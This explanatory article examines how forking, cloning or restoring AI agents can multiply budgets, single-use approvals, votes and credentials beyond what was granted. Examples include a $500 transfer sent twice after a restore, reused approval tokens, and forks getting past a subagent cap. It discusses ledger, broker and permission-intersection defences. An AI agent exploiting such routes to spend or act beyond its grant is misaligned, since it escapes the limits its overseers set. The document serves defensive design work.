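# Permissions and budgets when an AI agent's state is copied

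## What is copied when an AI agent is forked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or pay for things. Whoever deploys an agent has to give it something to act with, such as a budget, access to certain tools, approval for one transaction or, sometimes, a vote on a decision that needs two signatures. An entitlement is anything of this kind that a person or organisation has given an agent.

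To fork an AI agent is to create two or more running instances from its saved or live state. Every instance that exists after the fork is a copy, including one that continues in the original process, and the agent whose state they started from is their predecessor. If each copy holds everything the predecessor held, the copies can together do more than anyone with the right to grant authority has approved. This increase in authority is called authority inflation, and its size depends first on which parts of the agent the fork duplicates.

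### The parts of a deployed agent

Many agents share one model. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes the loop in which an agent uses a model. The model produces text piece by piece until it emits a marker that ends its turn. If the text contains a tool call, the surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and appends the result, and the model continues from the longer text. This loop doesn't change the model, so a fork need not copy it, and both copies of the agent can keep sending text to the same model.

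*AI Identity* (2026) separates the model from two things that people easily confuse with it. One is the configured agent, with its standing instructions, persona and tool grants. The other is the workload, meaning the particular process that is running on a particular host right now. A single configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Starting another workload from the same configuration gives a fresh agent with no past, whereas a fork also carries over what the first agent has accumulated:

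- The conversation. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, as Anthropic's *Work with sessions* explains, a session contains the prompt, every tool call, every result and every response, and the toolkit writes all of it to disk automatically.
- Memory that outlasts a conversation, such as notes and project instructions. Often these are ordinary files in the project directory or in a shared location.
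- Pending plans. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* lists what comes back when a user resumes a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the list includes unfinished goals and scheduled tasks that have not expired.
- Counters of turns, time or money. These can be fragile: on resuming, Claude Code keeps the goal but resets its turn count, timer and token-spend baseline.
- Credentials, the means by which an agent gets outside services to accept its requests. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, puts access tokens, device grants and live connections in a class of their own, apart from memory, because they amount to the agent's authority over external resources.

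Designs differ in where they keep an agent's permissions and credentials. In *Allen* (2025), a research framework, all agents are instances of one class and differ only in a state record, which includes their tool permissions and which the framework can copy exactly. OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps conversation history, configuration and credential state in the harness, according to Chen's *Unlocking the Codex harness* (2026). *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a more cautious design in which an intermediary holds the service credentials and makes the calls, and the agent never sees them. Copying such an agent does not copy the credentials, but it may produce two agents that the intermediary cannot tell apart.

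For this reason, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, distinguish an agent's body (its code and configuration), the registered identity under which it acts, and the budgets and permissions allocated to that identity. Two identical bodies can run with different budgets and permissions. In their scheme, matching content may justify reusing the code, but it never makes two agents count as one for authorization. The documentation for most of the products below describes no separate register of allocations, and what a copy may do depends on how it was made.

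### How copies come about

In the simplest case, a user forks a session to try a second approach without losing the first. In Anthropic's toolkit, the forked session gets its own identifier and a copy of the original's history, and the original stays as it was. Forking does not copy the files, so if either session edits one, the change is visible to every session in that directory.

Whether a fork keeps the permissions a user has granted depends on the command. In Claude Code, `/branch` copies the conversation and switches the running process to the new branch, so anything the user has allowed "for this session" remains allowed. The option `--fork-session` starts a separate process without those grants, and the user has to approve again. After `/branch`, the original stays on disk, and two instances run only if somebody resumes it. A user can also end up with two instances by accident, by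 resuming one session in two terminals without forking, and both processes then write to the same transcript. Codex also lets clients fork a conversation, and a 2025 proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a common interface between editors and agents, treats each fork as a new session with its own identifier.

Agents also fork themselves. A subagent is a helper that an agent starts for a side task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent begins with a fresh context and takes its tools from its own definition, while a forked one has the parent's entire conversation, instructions, model and tools, and returns only its final result. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) announced that forking had been turned on by default in interactive sessions, so Claude can start a fork without the user asking for one. A fork cannot start further forks, and by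 default Claude cannot start another subagent while 20 are running. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, offers a similar choice between "isolated" and "fork". People fork agents to reduce costs, not to multiply authority. Bengre and Curme (2026) explain in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* that a forked helper need not read the same files again and can reuse text the model has already processed.

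A bug in how forks are recorded can make copies multiply quickly. One example was reported on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, under the title *Spawning fork/self-fork agents geometrically duplicates subagent records → state.vscdb 30+ GB, freezes*. Starting from an empty chat, the user had the agent fork itself ten times in sequence, with each helper told only to reply "OK". Cursor's database then held 1,023 subagent records instead of ten, with the oldest appearing 512 times. Each call had copied every earlier record and added a new one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 records after n calls. A reply on the forum confirmed the bug. The duplicates were records, not running agents, so the report isn't evidence of overspending, but agents would multiply at the same rate if every fork also duplicated every live copy.

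Software can also clone an agent by copying the virtual machine or container it runs in, and it needs no information about the agent to do so. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) lists AgentENV, CubeSandbox and forkd as systems that snapshot or fork whole virtual machines, including memory, and E2B as a cloud service whose snapshots cover files but not live process memory. *BunshinRL* (2026), which forks workspaces so that agents in training can try several continuations from one point, describes how this works for a container, a lighter kind of isolated environment. The system briefly freezes the source and records its processes, threads, open files and the processor state it needs to resume. It then rebuilds these elsewhere, sharing unchanged memory with the source instead of copying it immediately. One frozen source can supply many clones, and each then runs independently. A clone of this kind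 carries whatever the process had in memory, including any password or half-finished payment.

A system can restrict a clone from the start. *TClone* (2026) forks a live desktop so that an agent can work on one version while the human keeps the other, and it can attach a different security profile to each agent's container. A branch that cannot reach anything outside its own files poses much less risk, but the prototype in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) isolates only the file system and cannot take back what a branch has sent over the network.

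A standby replica is a second instance that waits with recent state and takes over when the first one fails. It becomes a fork if it takes over while the first is still running, perhaps behind a broken network link. The nearest case Zhu and Wang work through is an upgrade in which the new version goes live, but a crash interrupts the step that should have shut out the old one, so both can reach the protected system for a while. The scenario is constructed, but a premature takeover would produce the same overlap.

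Finally, some agents rewrite their own code and keep several of the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system to which Zhu and Wang apply their scheme, keeps an archive of variants and derives later ones from them. The archive matters for authorization only when two variants run at once and each claims to be the rightful successor.

### Delegation, replacement and restoring a checkpoint

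Delegation and forking both increase the number of agents, but only delegation requires someone to make a new grant, because forked copies start with the authority the original already had. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, a task grant passes on part of the user's authority under stated conditions. Some systems use cryptography to ensure that further delegation can only narrow that authority.

Products can mix features of delegation and forking. An ordinary Claude Code subagent receives none of the parent's conversation, as in delegation, but it runs under the parent's credentials, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Bengre and Curme's example of a memory-keeping helper receives the full conversation but has its own file permissions. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, gives a fork the source's transcript and persona under a grant no wider than the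 source's. How much a helper knows is therefore a separate choice from how much it may do. A rule that no copy may exceed its source's grant limits each copy individually but does not limit their total.

Zhu and Wang define replacement as a single transaction that activates one successor and fences the predecessor, which means making it permanently unable to act even if it is still running. Both changes have to happen together so that there are never two active agents or none.

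Restoring a checkpoint returns an agent to an earlier saved state. *Planarian* (2026) treats rollback and forking as separate operations because a fork leaves the source branch running. Restoring an agent does not undo its effects on the outside world. L3M, for example, can rewind its own journaled state but cannot recall a web request, so a restored agent may try to spend or use something a second time. A restore can also effectively become a fork. *ACRFence* (2026) is a safeguard that logs irreversible tool calls. If a restored agent makes a call that differs in substance from the logged one, ACRFence blocks the agent and lets it continue only as an explicit fork with a new branch identifier.

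### A purchasing agent, and the terms of access control

Agents that buy things already exist, on a short lead. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, with which its agents can pay merchants as long as a person approves each purchase, as Wagman (2026) reports in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*. She adds that agents' permissions in practice still centre on price limits, timing and product details. Suppose a firm has gone a little further and given a purchasing agent these entitlements:

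- a spending limit of $100, of which the agent has spent $25;
- the right to read customer records;
- the right to send email outside the firm;
- a manager's approval for a single refund, so far unused;
- one of the two signatures that a large order needs.

The firm's original decision to hand these over is the root grant. The $75 left in the budget is the residual.

A permission covers a specific operation that the agent may request, such as reading a customer's record. Authority is wider and includes every effect the agent can cause with its permissions, directly or through others. This agent may read records and send outside email, so its authority includes emailing the customer list to a stranger, even if the firm never realized it was allowing that.

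To use a permission, the agent usually has to present a credential, such as a key to the firm's email service. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If a fork copies the email token, both the original agent and the copy can repeatedly use it to send messages.

Two further pieces, the ledger and the broker, belong outside the agent, where it cannot edit them. The ledger records who holds what and what they have spent. In this example, it shows that the purchasing agent has spent $25 out of a $100 limit. Protected actions must pass through the broker. When the agent asks to buy a $30 keyboard, the broker checks the ledger, finds $75 remaining, allows the payment and records it. Zhu and Wang's design combines the check and the debit into one operation so that a second request cannot be processed between them.

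Sometimes the keyboard order goes through but the connection drops before the receipt arrives, so the agent doesn't know the order succeeded and sends it again. An idempotency key prevents a duplicate order. It is an identifier sent with each request, and a server that receives the same key twice carries out the order only once. When Zhu and Wang's broker receives an exact repeat, it returns the earlier receipt without a second debit. It rejects a different request that uses the same key.

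Before any keyboard is bought, an employee forks the agent once to compare two suppliers side by side, so two instances, A and B, are now running. Both have the same conversation history, which shows $25 spent and $75 remaining. Both also have the manager's message approving a refund, the standing instruction that the agent may sign for large orders, and any credentials that were stored in the agent's files or memory. The firm has granted nothing new, and its ledger still has a single entry for one purchasing agent.

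## How copying increases total authority

The fork puts more of the firm's money at risk only if A and B can together spend more than the remaining $75.

### Measuring the increase

Let D be the money already spent under the root grant, and let M be the most that all live copies together could still spend. The possible total is T = D + M. A fork causes authority inflation in the budget if T rises after the fork and nobody entitled to grant authority has approved a larger sum. For the purchasing agent, T was $25 + $75 = $100 before the fork. If A and B can each spend $75, T is now $25 + $150 = $175.

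M is a joint maximum, so it can be lower than the sum of the balances the copies report. If A and B draw on one account holding $75, each can correctly report that it could spend $75, but together they can spend only $75, and T stays at $100.

The definition includes D because spending can hide the increase. Suppose A and B have $75 each and A spends $50, leaving balances of $25 and $75. These add up to the firm's original limit of $100, so an auditor who looked only at the balances would find nothing wrong. But the firm has already paid out $75, so its total spending could still reach $175.

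Zhu and Wang state their bound on budgets in the same form:

spent under the root grant + residuals of all live agents ≤ root grant

A separate ceiling limits what the live agents hold at any one time, regardless of past spending. When a firm issues a new, independent grant, the lifetime account starts again from zero under that grant, but the ceiling still applies.

Much of an agent's authority isn't covered by a budget. In Zhu and Wang's model, an agent holds three things: the effects it may cause, its budgets, and a count of the holders of each permission that the grantor wants counted. Zhu and Wang combine two agents by adding their budgets and counts and merging their effects, so that an effect both agents can cause appears only once. If two copies may read the same customer records, they can cause no effect that one copy couldn't, and the only change in the model is that the number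 of holders rises from one to two.

### Where the system keeps the limit

The same $100 limit gives different totals after a fork, depending on where the number is stored.

| Where the limit is | Possible total after one fork | After three rounds in which every copy forks |
|---|---|---|
| A counter in the agent's own state | $175 | $625 |
| One account balance on a server | $100 | $100 |
| A fresh $100 limit for every new session | $200 | $800 |

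If the agent's state includes a counter, the fork copies it too. After that, A's purchases reduce A's counter but not B's.

When the balance is kept on a server, all copies share it and compete for it. If A spends $60, B's history still shows $75 remaining, and B's order for a $30 keyboard fails. The firm does not overspend, but B may have planned its work around money that A has already spent. Preventing overspending requires checking and debiting the balance in a single step, as the broker does. Otherwise, two $75 orders that arrive together could both pass the check.

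Limits per session are harder to judge, because they can be kept outside the agent and still multiply. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for chains of agents that delegate to one another, gives each session a budget with six ceilings, including one on irreversible effects and one on computing cost. The surrounding infrastructure sets the ceilings when the session starts, and the agent cannot negotiate them. The infrastructure also keeps the tally, so copying the agent's memory would not change it. But some products, including Anthropic's toolkit, treat a fork as a new session. If a firm's system gave every new session its own $100 budget, B would start with more money than A had left. That is why the bottom row of the table grows faster than the top one.

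Limits attached to a credential work the same way. If A and B share a company card with a $100 limit, they can spend $100 in total, or $200 if B gets its own card with the same limit. Sharing the card keeps the total at $100, but the firm can't tell from the card statement which copy made each purchase.

A system can also count every new worker's task against a shared limit kept outside the agents. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a design for agents that evolve programs, in which a control layer issues an identifier for each task and never issues more than the run's task budget allows. If the coordinating agent starts more workers than the budget covers, no identifiers are left for the extra workers and they get no task. This limit holds whether or not the coordinator cooperates. But it applies only to tasks, so any computing the extra workers use once started needs a separate limit.

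### How fast the total grows

When the counter is in the agent's state, each additional copy raises T by exactly the residual of the agent it came from. Forking an agent that has spent its whole budget adds nothing, and forking one that has spent nothing doubles the total. If every copy forks in every round, there are 2ⁿ copies after n rounds, each with $75, so

T = 25 + 75 × 2ⁿ dollars.

This gives a possible total of $175 after one round, $325 after two, $625 after three and $76,825 after ten. If only one copy forks in each round, the number of copies rises by one each time, and the possible total is $325 after three rounds and $850 after ten.

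The formula assumes that no copy spends anything between rounds. Spending doesn't lower T, but it leaves less for the next fork to duplicate. If A and B each spend $50 after the first round and then both fork, the total reaches $225 instead of $325.

All of these figures are the most the copies could spend. Actual spending may be lower, and two copies that compare suppliers may buy nothing. But because the copies start from the same history and plans, an obvious risk is that both place the same order.

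### The precedent of Unix fork

Unix-family operating systems have for about fifty years had an operation called fork, which creates a second running program, or process, from an existing one. Its designers had to decide what the new process receives. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)*, the two processes have separate memories with the same content at the moment of the fork, and later changes in one do not affect the other. A spending counter in memory would behave like the one in the top row of the table.

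Open files behave more like the server balance, because both processes share one record of each open file, including the current position. If the parent reads the first hundred bytes, the child's next read starts after them.

Unix also has several kinds of resource limits, and a fork affects them differently. The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* describes a limit on the processor time a process may use. A child inherits this limit, but its processor time is counted from zero. If the limit is 60 seconds and a process forks after using 50, the parent can use 10 more and the child a full 60. The total is then 120 seconds instead of 60, the same doubling that occurs when every session gets a fresh limit.

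The limit on the number of processes, by contrast, applies to a user. Once a user's processes reach it, any further fork fails, although processes with certain administrative privileges are exempt. For memory that a program locks in place, Linux applies the same configured limit to each process's ordinary locked memory and, separately, to the user's total for certain shared memory. The configured number alone therefore does not determine how much memory the user's processes can lock in total.

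Linux can also limit a whole group of processes, called a control group. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that a new process starts in its parent's group and that a lower group cannot override restrictions set higher in the hierarchy. One such restriction caps the number of processes in a group and all the groups below it (Linux Programmer's Manual, *CGROUPS(7)*). A fork therefore adds a process without raising the group's limit. The equivalent for an AI agent is to attach a limit to the root grant and keep every copy under it.

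*A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) argues that Unix fork was a clever shortcut for the machines of the 1970s but has become a liability. Some of the paper's complaints apply to agents almost unchanged. A forked child inherits everything by default, so the programmer has to remember to close files and erase secrets that the child doesn't need. The paper says this violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its work requires. It contrasts fork with Windows, where a program that creates a process specifies what the new process gets. The Unix standard also now lists 25 special cases in how the parent's state passes to the child.

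One of the bugs they describe closely resembles a duplicated order. Programs often collect output in memory before writing it to a file or a screen. If a program forks while output is waiting, both processes hold the waiting text, and both may write it. To prevent this, the programmer has to write out the text before forking. Similarly, if an agent is copied while it has an unsent payment in its plans, both copies may send the payment.

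Baumann and colleagues also describe a dispute over how to budget memory when a process forks. Linux saves space by letting parent and child share memory until one of them changes it, but in the worst case the two will eventually need twice as much. One policy is to refuse the fork unless the system could cover that worst case, which blocks many forks that would never have needed the extra memory. Linux by default allows the fork and terminates processes if memory runs out later. The database Redis, which forks to save its data, advises users to keep this default because it could otherwise use only half of the machine's memory. A firm that forks its purchasing agent faces a similar choice between setting money aside for each copy in advance and letting the copies proceed with the risk that the money runs out.

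The comparison has one serious weakness. The operating system carries out every fork itself, so it records each new process and its parent. A payment service that receives requests from two clones of a virtual machine may have no sign that the machine was cloned.

### Which entitlements multiply

Money is only one of the things the firm gave its purchasing agent. The others respond to copying in their own ways.

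- Consumable budgets. Copying can duplicate whatever is left, here $75. Anything that an agent uses up in measurable amounts belongs in this class, such as model tokens or computing time.
- Rate and concurrency limits. Suppose the firm also allows the agent ten outside emails an hour. If each copy has its own counter, A and B can send twenty. A limit on how many agents run at once can fail in another way, when forks don't have to obey it. Claude Code's default cap on running subagents has this gap: the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that a fork made with the `/subtask` command takes a slot without being blocked, so the count can pass 20.
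- Single-use approvals. Neither copy has a record of using the manager's approval, so if nothing outside the agents marks it as used, each can issue a refund. An idempotency key prevents this only if both copies send the same key, for instance because the agent chose it before the fork. If each copy makes a new key, the server receives what look like two separate refunds.
- Reusable permissions. Both copies can read customer records and send outside email as often as they like. The list of things they can do is the same as before the fork, but twice as many agents can do them.
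- Forbidden combinations. The firm may want no agent to be able both to read customer records and to send email outside. The predecessor already had both permissions, so an exact copy creates no new combination. If the firm tries to repair this by giving one permission to A and the other to B, the two can still pass the data between them.
- Votes. A large order needs two signatures, and the agent supplies one. If the system counts A's and B's signatures separately, a single fork is enough to approve the order without the second signer.

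Each extra copy of the budget adds another $75. But large orders need two signatures, so a second copy makes all of them possible, and a third adds no further signing authority.

The classes also differ in how long the damage lasts. If the firm stops B, the number of running agents and the hourly email rate return to normal immediately, but stopping B does not bring back money it has spent or recall emails it has sent.

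### Why limiting each copy does not limit the group

It is tempting to think that a fork is harmless as long as no copy gets more than its predecessor had. Applied to an agent with an unspent limit of $100, the argument runs as follows:

1. The firm authorized the predecessor to spend at most $100.
2. No copy has a higher limit than the predecessor had.
3. The payment system refuses any purchase that would take a copy over its own limit.
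4. So no copy spends more than $100.
5. So the copies together spend no more than $100.

Step 4 follows from the three premises, but step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because a limit on each member of a group isn't a limit on the group's total.

Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which all the premises hold. An agent is allowed to submit one kind of payment, spend at most 100 units and run in one production slot. It produces two candidate successors. Both contain harmless code changes, and each passes a check against the predecessor's limits. If successors are evaluated separately, each receives the predecessor's grant. Together they can spend 200 units and run in two slots, even though no individual check failed. If the predecessor also kept running with its grant intact, the three agents could spend 300 units.

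The example refutes the general rule, and the result requires neither a faulty check nor a malicious agent. Because the example is constructed, it is not evidence of how often firms lose money this way.

The argument probably persuades people because it works for many other restrictions. For example, if no copy can open the payroll file, the group can't either. In Zhu and Wang's terms, merging two identical lists of effects gives the same list, while adding two identical budgets gives twice the budget. The reasoning can also fail for effects, because copies that each hold part of a forbidden combination may complete it together.

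Delegation designs often contain a rule like this. In *Bounded Agents*, for example, budget ceilings can only fall as authority passes from a user to an agent and on to its helpers. Such a rule compares each agent with the one above it. When an agent is copied, the rule compares each copy with their common predecessor but doesn't check the copies' total. For step 5 to be valid, the argument also needs the premise that the limits of all live copies, including the predecessor if it is still running, add up to no more than the predecessor had left.

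### Whether copying a read permission adds anything

Someone could object that this argument applies to money but not to read permissions. An agent that is allowed to read every customer record can already learn everything in the database. A second agent with the same permission can learn nothing more, so it is hard to see what authority the fork has added.

One measure of authority supports the objection. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding agents in 13 configurations. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working directory or reading a credentials file, and determined which participants could bring about each one, alone or together. Its System Authority measure is the share of these outcomes that a configuration makes possible. Each outcome counts once, however many agents could produce it, so adding an identical agent does not change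 the figure.

The same study also scores each participant's authority. In the mode of OpenAI's Codex that asks the user for approval, the main assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. Chen and colleagues count each joint outcome as half, so the assistant scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. The helper assistants it spawns also score 0.764. In the mode with full access, the main assistant and its helpers all score 1.000. Spawning helpers therefore raises the total of the scores without lowering the main assistant's. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. They distinguish it from authority separation, in which a new participant's agreement becomes necessary for an outcome, as when someone adds a reviewer.

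The objection is therefore correct about which records the agents can access, but it omits at least three things a firm may care about.

Speed is the easiest effect of copying to quantify. Suppose a database holds 48,000 records and lets each session read 100 a minute. One agent needs eight hours to read everything, while eight copies dividing the work need one hour. If someone notices the traffic after two hours, a single agent will have read a quarter of the records, but the eight copies will have finished an hour earlier. A limit on the copies' combined rate would remove this difference.

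Copying also increases the exposure of customer data, because each copy holds the data in memory and might be tricked by a malicious web page or email into revealing it. If each of eight copies independently had a 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7.7%. Real copies aren't independent, because they share a model and a history and tend to have the same weaknesses. A trick that fails on one may well fail on all of them, which would make the combined risk smaller. But copies that work on different tasks read different web pages and emails, which gives an attacker more opportunities.

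Finally, having more holders makes it harder for the firm to revoke the permission and investigate misuse. After three rounds of forking, one agent has become eight, and the firm has to stop all of them to withdraw access, though some may be offline. If they all use the same credential, the access log won't show which of them read a given record.

The weight of these points depends on what the agents are reading. The objection seems right for a public price list, where a firm has little reason to count the readers. For customer records, the firm would need to say in the root grant how many agents may hold the permission, or how fast they may read in total. Zhu and Wang's general model allows for such a count. The program they built to test it is stricter and never lets two live agents hold the same permission, so A and B could not both read the customer records even if both needed to for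 their work.

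## Restored checkpoints that bring back spent budgets and used approvals

A cap on how many live agents may hold a permission does not limit copies that run one after another. Suppose the firm saves a checkpoint of its purchasing agent when the agent has spent $25 and has $75 left. The agent then spends another $60, issues the refund that the manager approved, and crashes, so the firm restores the checkpoint. Only one instance is running, but its history ends before the $60 and the refund, so it shows $75 remaining and an unused approval.

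Restoring a checkpoint is therefore a fork in which the two copies run one after the other. The crashed run and the restored run started from the same saved state, as A and B did, and each could use whatever that state contained. But the crashed run has already acted on the world, and the restored run's state has no record of those actions.

The firm has now spent $85. If the agent keeps the balance in its own state, it can spend $75 more, so the possible total T is $160. A restore raises T by whatever the agent spent after the checkpoint. If the agent spends the full $75 before each restore of the same checkpoint, T reaches 100 + 75k dollars after k restores. After three restores, T is $325, even though only one agent was ever running at a time.

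Keeping the balance on a server prevents this, because the restored agent would find only $15 in the account. But it doesn't stop the agent from repeating a purchase it can still afford. If the crashed run had bought only a $30 keyboard, the restored run could buy a second one and the firm would still be within its $100 budget.

The ability to resume or restore is now a normal feature of agent software. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, found that all five agent systems it examined document this ability at least in part. Wu, Li and colleagues found in *Safe to Resume?* (2026) that continuing may be unsafe even when the saved state is restored exactly.

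### A $500 transfer made twice

In an example from *ACRFence*, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random identifier for the transfer and the bank carries it out, but the agent crashes at a later step. The software that runs the agent and saves its checkpoints then restores the state from before the transfer, and the agent sends the $500 again with a new identifier. The bank has no record of that identifier, so it treats the request as a new payment. Bob receives $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

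The identifier was supposed to work as an idempotency key, but the agent chose it after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it. An ordinary program that picks a random key can lose it the same way. The standard fix is to record the random value once and reuse it on every retry.

That fix assumes that the program will send the same request again. A language model writes the request from scratch each time and may change the wording, the arguments or the identifier. Even if the model is set to always choose its most likely output, small rounding differences in the processor's arithmetic can change which word it picks.

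The surrounding software could fix some of this without making the model predictable. It could choose the key instead of leaving that to the model, for instance by deriving it from an order number, and keep it outside the checkpoint. The repeated transfer would then arrive with its original key, and a broker like Zhu and Wang's would not pay Bob again. But the software has to know whether the agent is retrying the same transfer or making a new one, because a user may want to pay Bob twice.

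*ACRFence* tested how often restores cause duplicates by running Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B, connected to a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. Each checkpoint came after the agent had finished its checks and just before the irreversible action. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate and none of the ten runs without a restore did, which is good evidence that the restores caused the duplicates.

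Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the trials were independent, a true rate of 74% would still produce ten duplicates out of ten about one time in twenty. The experiment also used only one model and one agent program, and the simulated bank checked for duplicates only by comparing identifiers. A real bank might flag two equal payments to the same person within a few minutes.

The researchers also collected at least 45 issues reporting repeated or stale actions across 12 agent frameworks. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps can run again when an agent resumes and said the problem was hard to fix in that architecture. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. However, some of the reports concern ordinary retries, or tools that ran twice after a user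 approved them. The reports show that repeated actions occur in many frameworks, but not how often, or how many of them came from restoring a checkpoint.

### Approvals that come back

If the manager's refund approval is a digitally signed token, a service that checks only the signature will accept it again from the restored run, because the signature is still valid.

*ACRFence* tested this with two versions of the approval service. One checked only signatures and accepted the reused token in both trials. The other kept a list of used tokens and rejected every attempt. Two trials are very weak evidence for a rate, but the result follows almost directly from the rule each service applied.

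Recording use on the server is the simplest remedy, and it is probably enough for single-use approvals as long as the record survives. It would not have stopped the second transfer to Bob, which needed no token and carried a new identifier. A firm could protect payments the same way by requiring a separate single-use approval for each one. The restored agent would then have only the token it had already used, which the bank or broker would refuse.

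The approval should also name the action it covers. Otherwise an agent could take a manager's approval for one customer's refund and use it to refund another customer. A list of used tokens wouldn't prevent this, because it only blocks a token's second use.

All of this fails if the server is also restored to an earlier state. In 2024 a user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and tokens for other software, reported using a single-use token to create a snapshot of Vault's database. After restoring the snapshot, the user found that the token had reappeared and that Vault could not revoke it. The token was presumably still valid when Vault copied the database, so the copy included it.

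### Returning the earlier result or starting a new branch

A used-token list can't recognise a payment that the agent has rewritten. The log that *ACRFence* proposes is meant to. A proxy between the agent and its tools keeps it, and each entry includes the tool's name, the arguments and the branch of the conversation from which the call came. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It is supposed to ignore details that normally vary between runs, such as timestamps and request identifiers, and look at details that express what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

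- The agent asks to send Bob the same $500 under a new identifier. The proxy returns the bank's original response without contacting the bank, and the agent carries on from there.
- The agent asks to send the money to somebody else. The proxy blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires a new branch.
- The agent is about to use a token that it has already used. The proxy tells it so before it makes the call.

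The researchers chose a language model for the comparison so that nobody would have to mark the fields that matter for each tool. The comparison is also the part of the defence most likely to go wrong. If the model mistakes a deliberate second payment for a repeat, the agent receives an old receipt and reports a payment that never happened. The researchers acknowledge that the model could misclassify calls or that someone could deceive it. Their experiments show that the problem exists, but they did not build the defence, so its error rate is unknown.

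People often restore an agent to try something different, so it makes sense to require a new branch for a changed request rather than block it. But a branch identifier only shows that the second run is a separate copy, and the proposal has no rule for how much the new branch may spend. If the purchasing agent's new branch received the $75 in the checkpoint, T would be $160, the same as without the defence. The firm still has to calculate what is left after the crashed run's spending and allocate the new branch's budget from that.

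If the agent crashes after sending a payment but before the proxy logs the bank's answer, the proxy has no earlier result to return. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that handles this case by recording each action, and reserving the permission and budget it needs, before contacting the outside service. After a crash, the runtime finds one of three situations.

If the runtime finds no record, it never sent the request. If it finds a record and can establish that sending had not begun, it cancels the action and releases what it had reserved. If sending may have begun, it marks the outcome as unknown, counts the permission as used, and does not send the request again. It also charges the largest amount it had reserved, unless it has a better measurement. A timeout or missing reply isn't evidence that nothing happened. Only positive confirmation, such as a receipt that the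 service can supply on request, can resolve the unknown outcome.

Agent libOS's budgets measure things such as model calls, tokens and bytes, not money. Applied to the $30 keyboard, the same rule would treat the $30 as spent until the merchant confirmed that there was no order. The firm might temporarily be unable to use $30 that never left its account, and the task would wait for a person to look at it. For a payment, that delay usually does less harm than a duplicate.

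Zhang does not claim that the runtime makes every action happen exactly once. An outside service can misreport its actions, and software that reaches the service without going through the runtime is not subject to the rule. Older crash-recovery systems have similar limits. Microsoft's Durable Functions comes with a proof that certain programs behave as if no failure had occurred, but the proof excludes calls to outside services, where retries can produce visible duplicates. ExoFlow covers outside actions only if repeating them is harmless or the application supplies a safe way to undo them.

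Undoing the crashed run's actions would also make the restored state accurate. If the bank took back the first $500, the agent's history would again match the world. This is rare in practice. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting state and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it took.

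Even the figure of 27 overstates how much work addresses this problem, because it combines systems that restore an agent's memory, systems that compensate for a half-finished task, and systems that reverse an effect in the outside world. The survey considers the last group even rarer. It included a deliberate search for work on recovery, so the scarcity isn't simply a result of looking elsewhere. The survey describes its counts as estimates for the works it found, not as a census.

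### Restoring only the permissions that are still valid

A checkpoint also brings back permissions that the firm has withdrawn since. Agent libOS deals with this by intersecting the saved permissions with the current ones:

permissions after the restore = permissions in the checkpoint ∩ permissions held now

Suppose the firm saves a checkpoint of the purchasing agent on Monday. On Tuesday the firm withdraws the agent's right to send outside email and gives it access to a supplier's price list, and the agent uses its refund approval. On Wednesday the firm starts a new copy from Monday's checkpoint.

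| Entitlement | In Monday's checkpoint | Held on Wednesday | In the new copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send email outside the firm | Yes | No, withdrawn | No |
| Issue one refund | Yes | No, used | No |
| Read the supplier's price list | No | Yes | No |

The new copy can never end up with a permission that the firm has withdrawn. It may lack some that it needs, as with the price list, and somebody then has to grant those again. This is a reasonable default because a missing permission leads to a request to a manager, whereas a withdrawn permission that comes back may go unnoticed.

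Intersection alone can still duplicate a single-use approval. If nobody had used the refund approval by Wednesday, it would appear in both sets, and the new copy would receive it. The original agent might still be running and hold it as well, so the firm could pay two refunds. When Agent libOS starts a new process from a checkpoint, it therefore drops every permission with a limited number of uses, along with revoked and expired ones. It also discards the saved agent's pending actions, so the new process won't send a payment that the old one had planned. As a result, a manager may have to repeat an approval that nobody used.

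For money, the nearest equivalent of an intersection is the lower of the saved and current balances, but this works only if the earlier run has stopped. With $75 in the checkpoint and $15 in the account, the restored agent would get $15. If the earlier run is still active with its own $15, the two can spend $30 between them, and T rises to $115. Agent libOS instead reserves a new process's budget from its parent's current balance, so the same money is never available to both.

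Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. Of 119 effects, such as changes to files, none was unauthorised, and the runtime refused none that it should have allowed. Zhang then removed the rule that narrows a forked process's permissions and ran the tasks again. This time, one of 120 effects was unauthorised, and one of the 33 tasks failed its safety check. The rule evidently has an effect, but only one task in the set depended on it.

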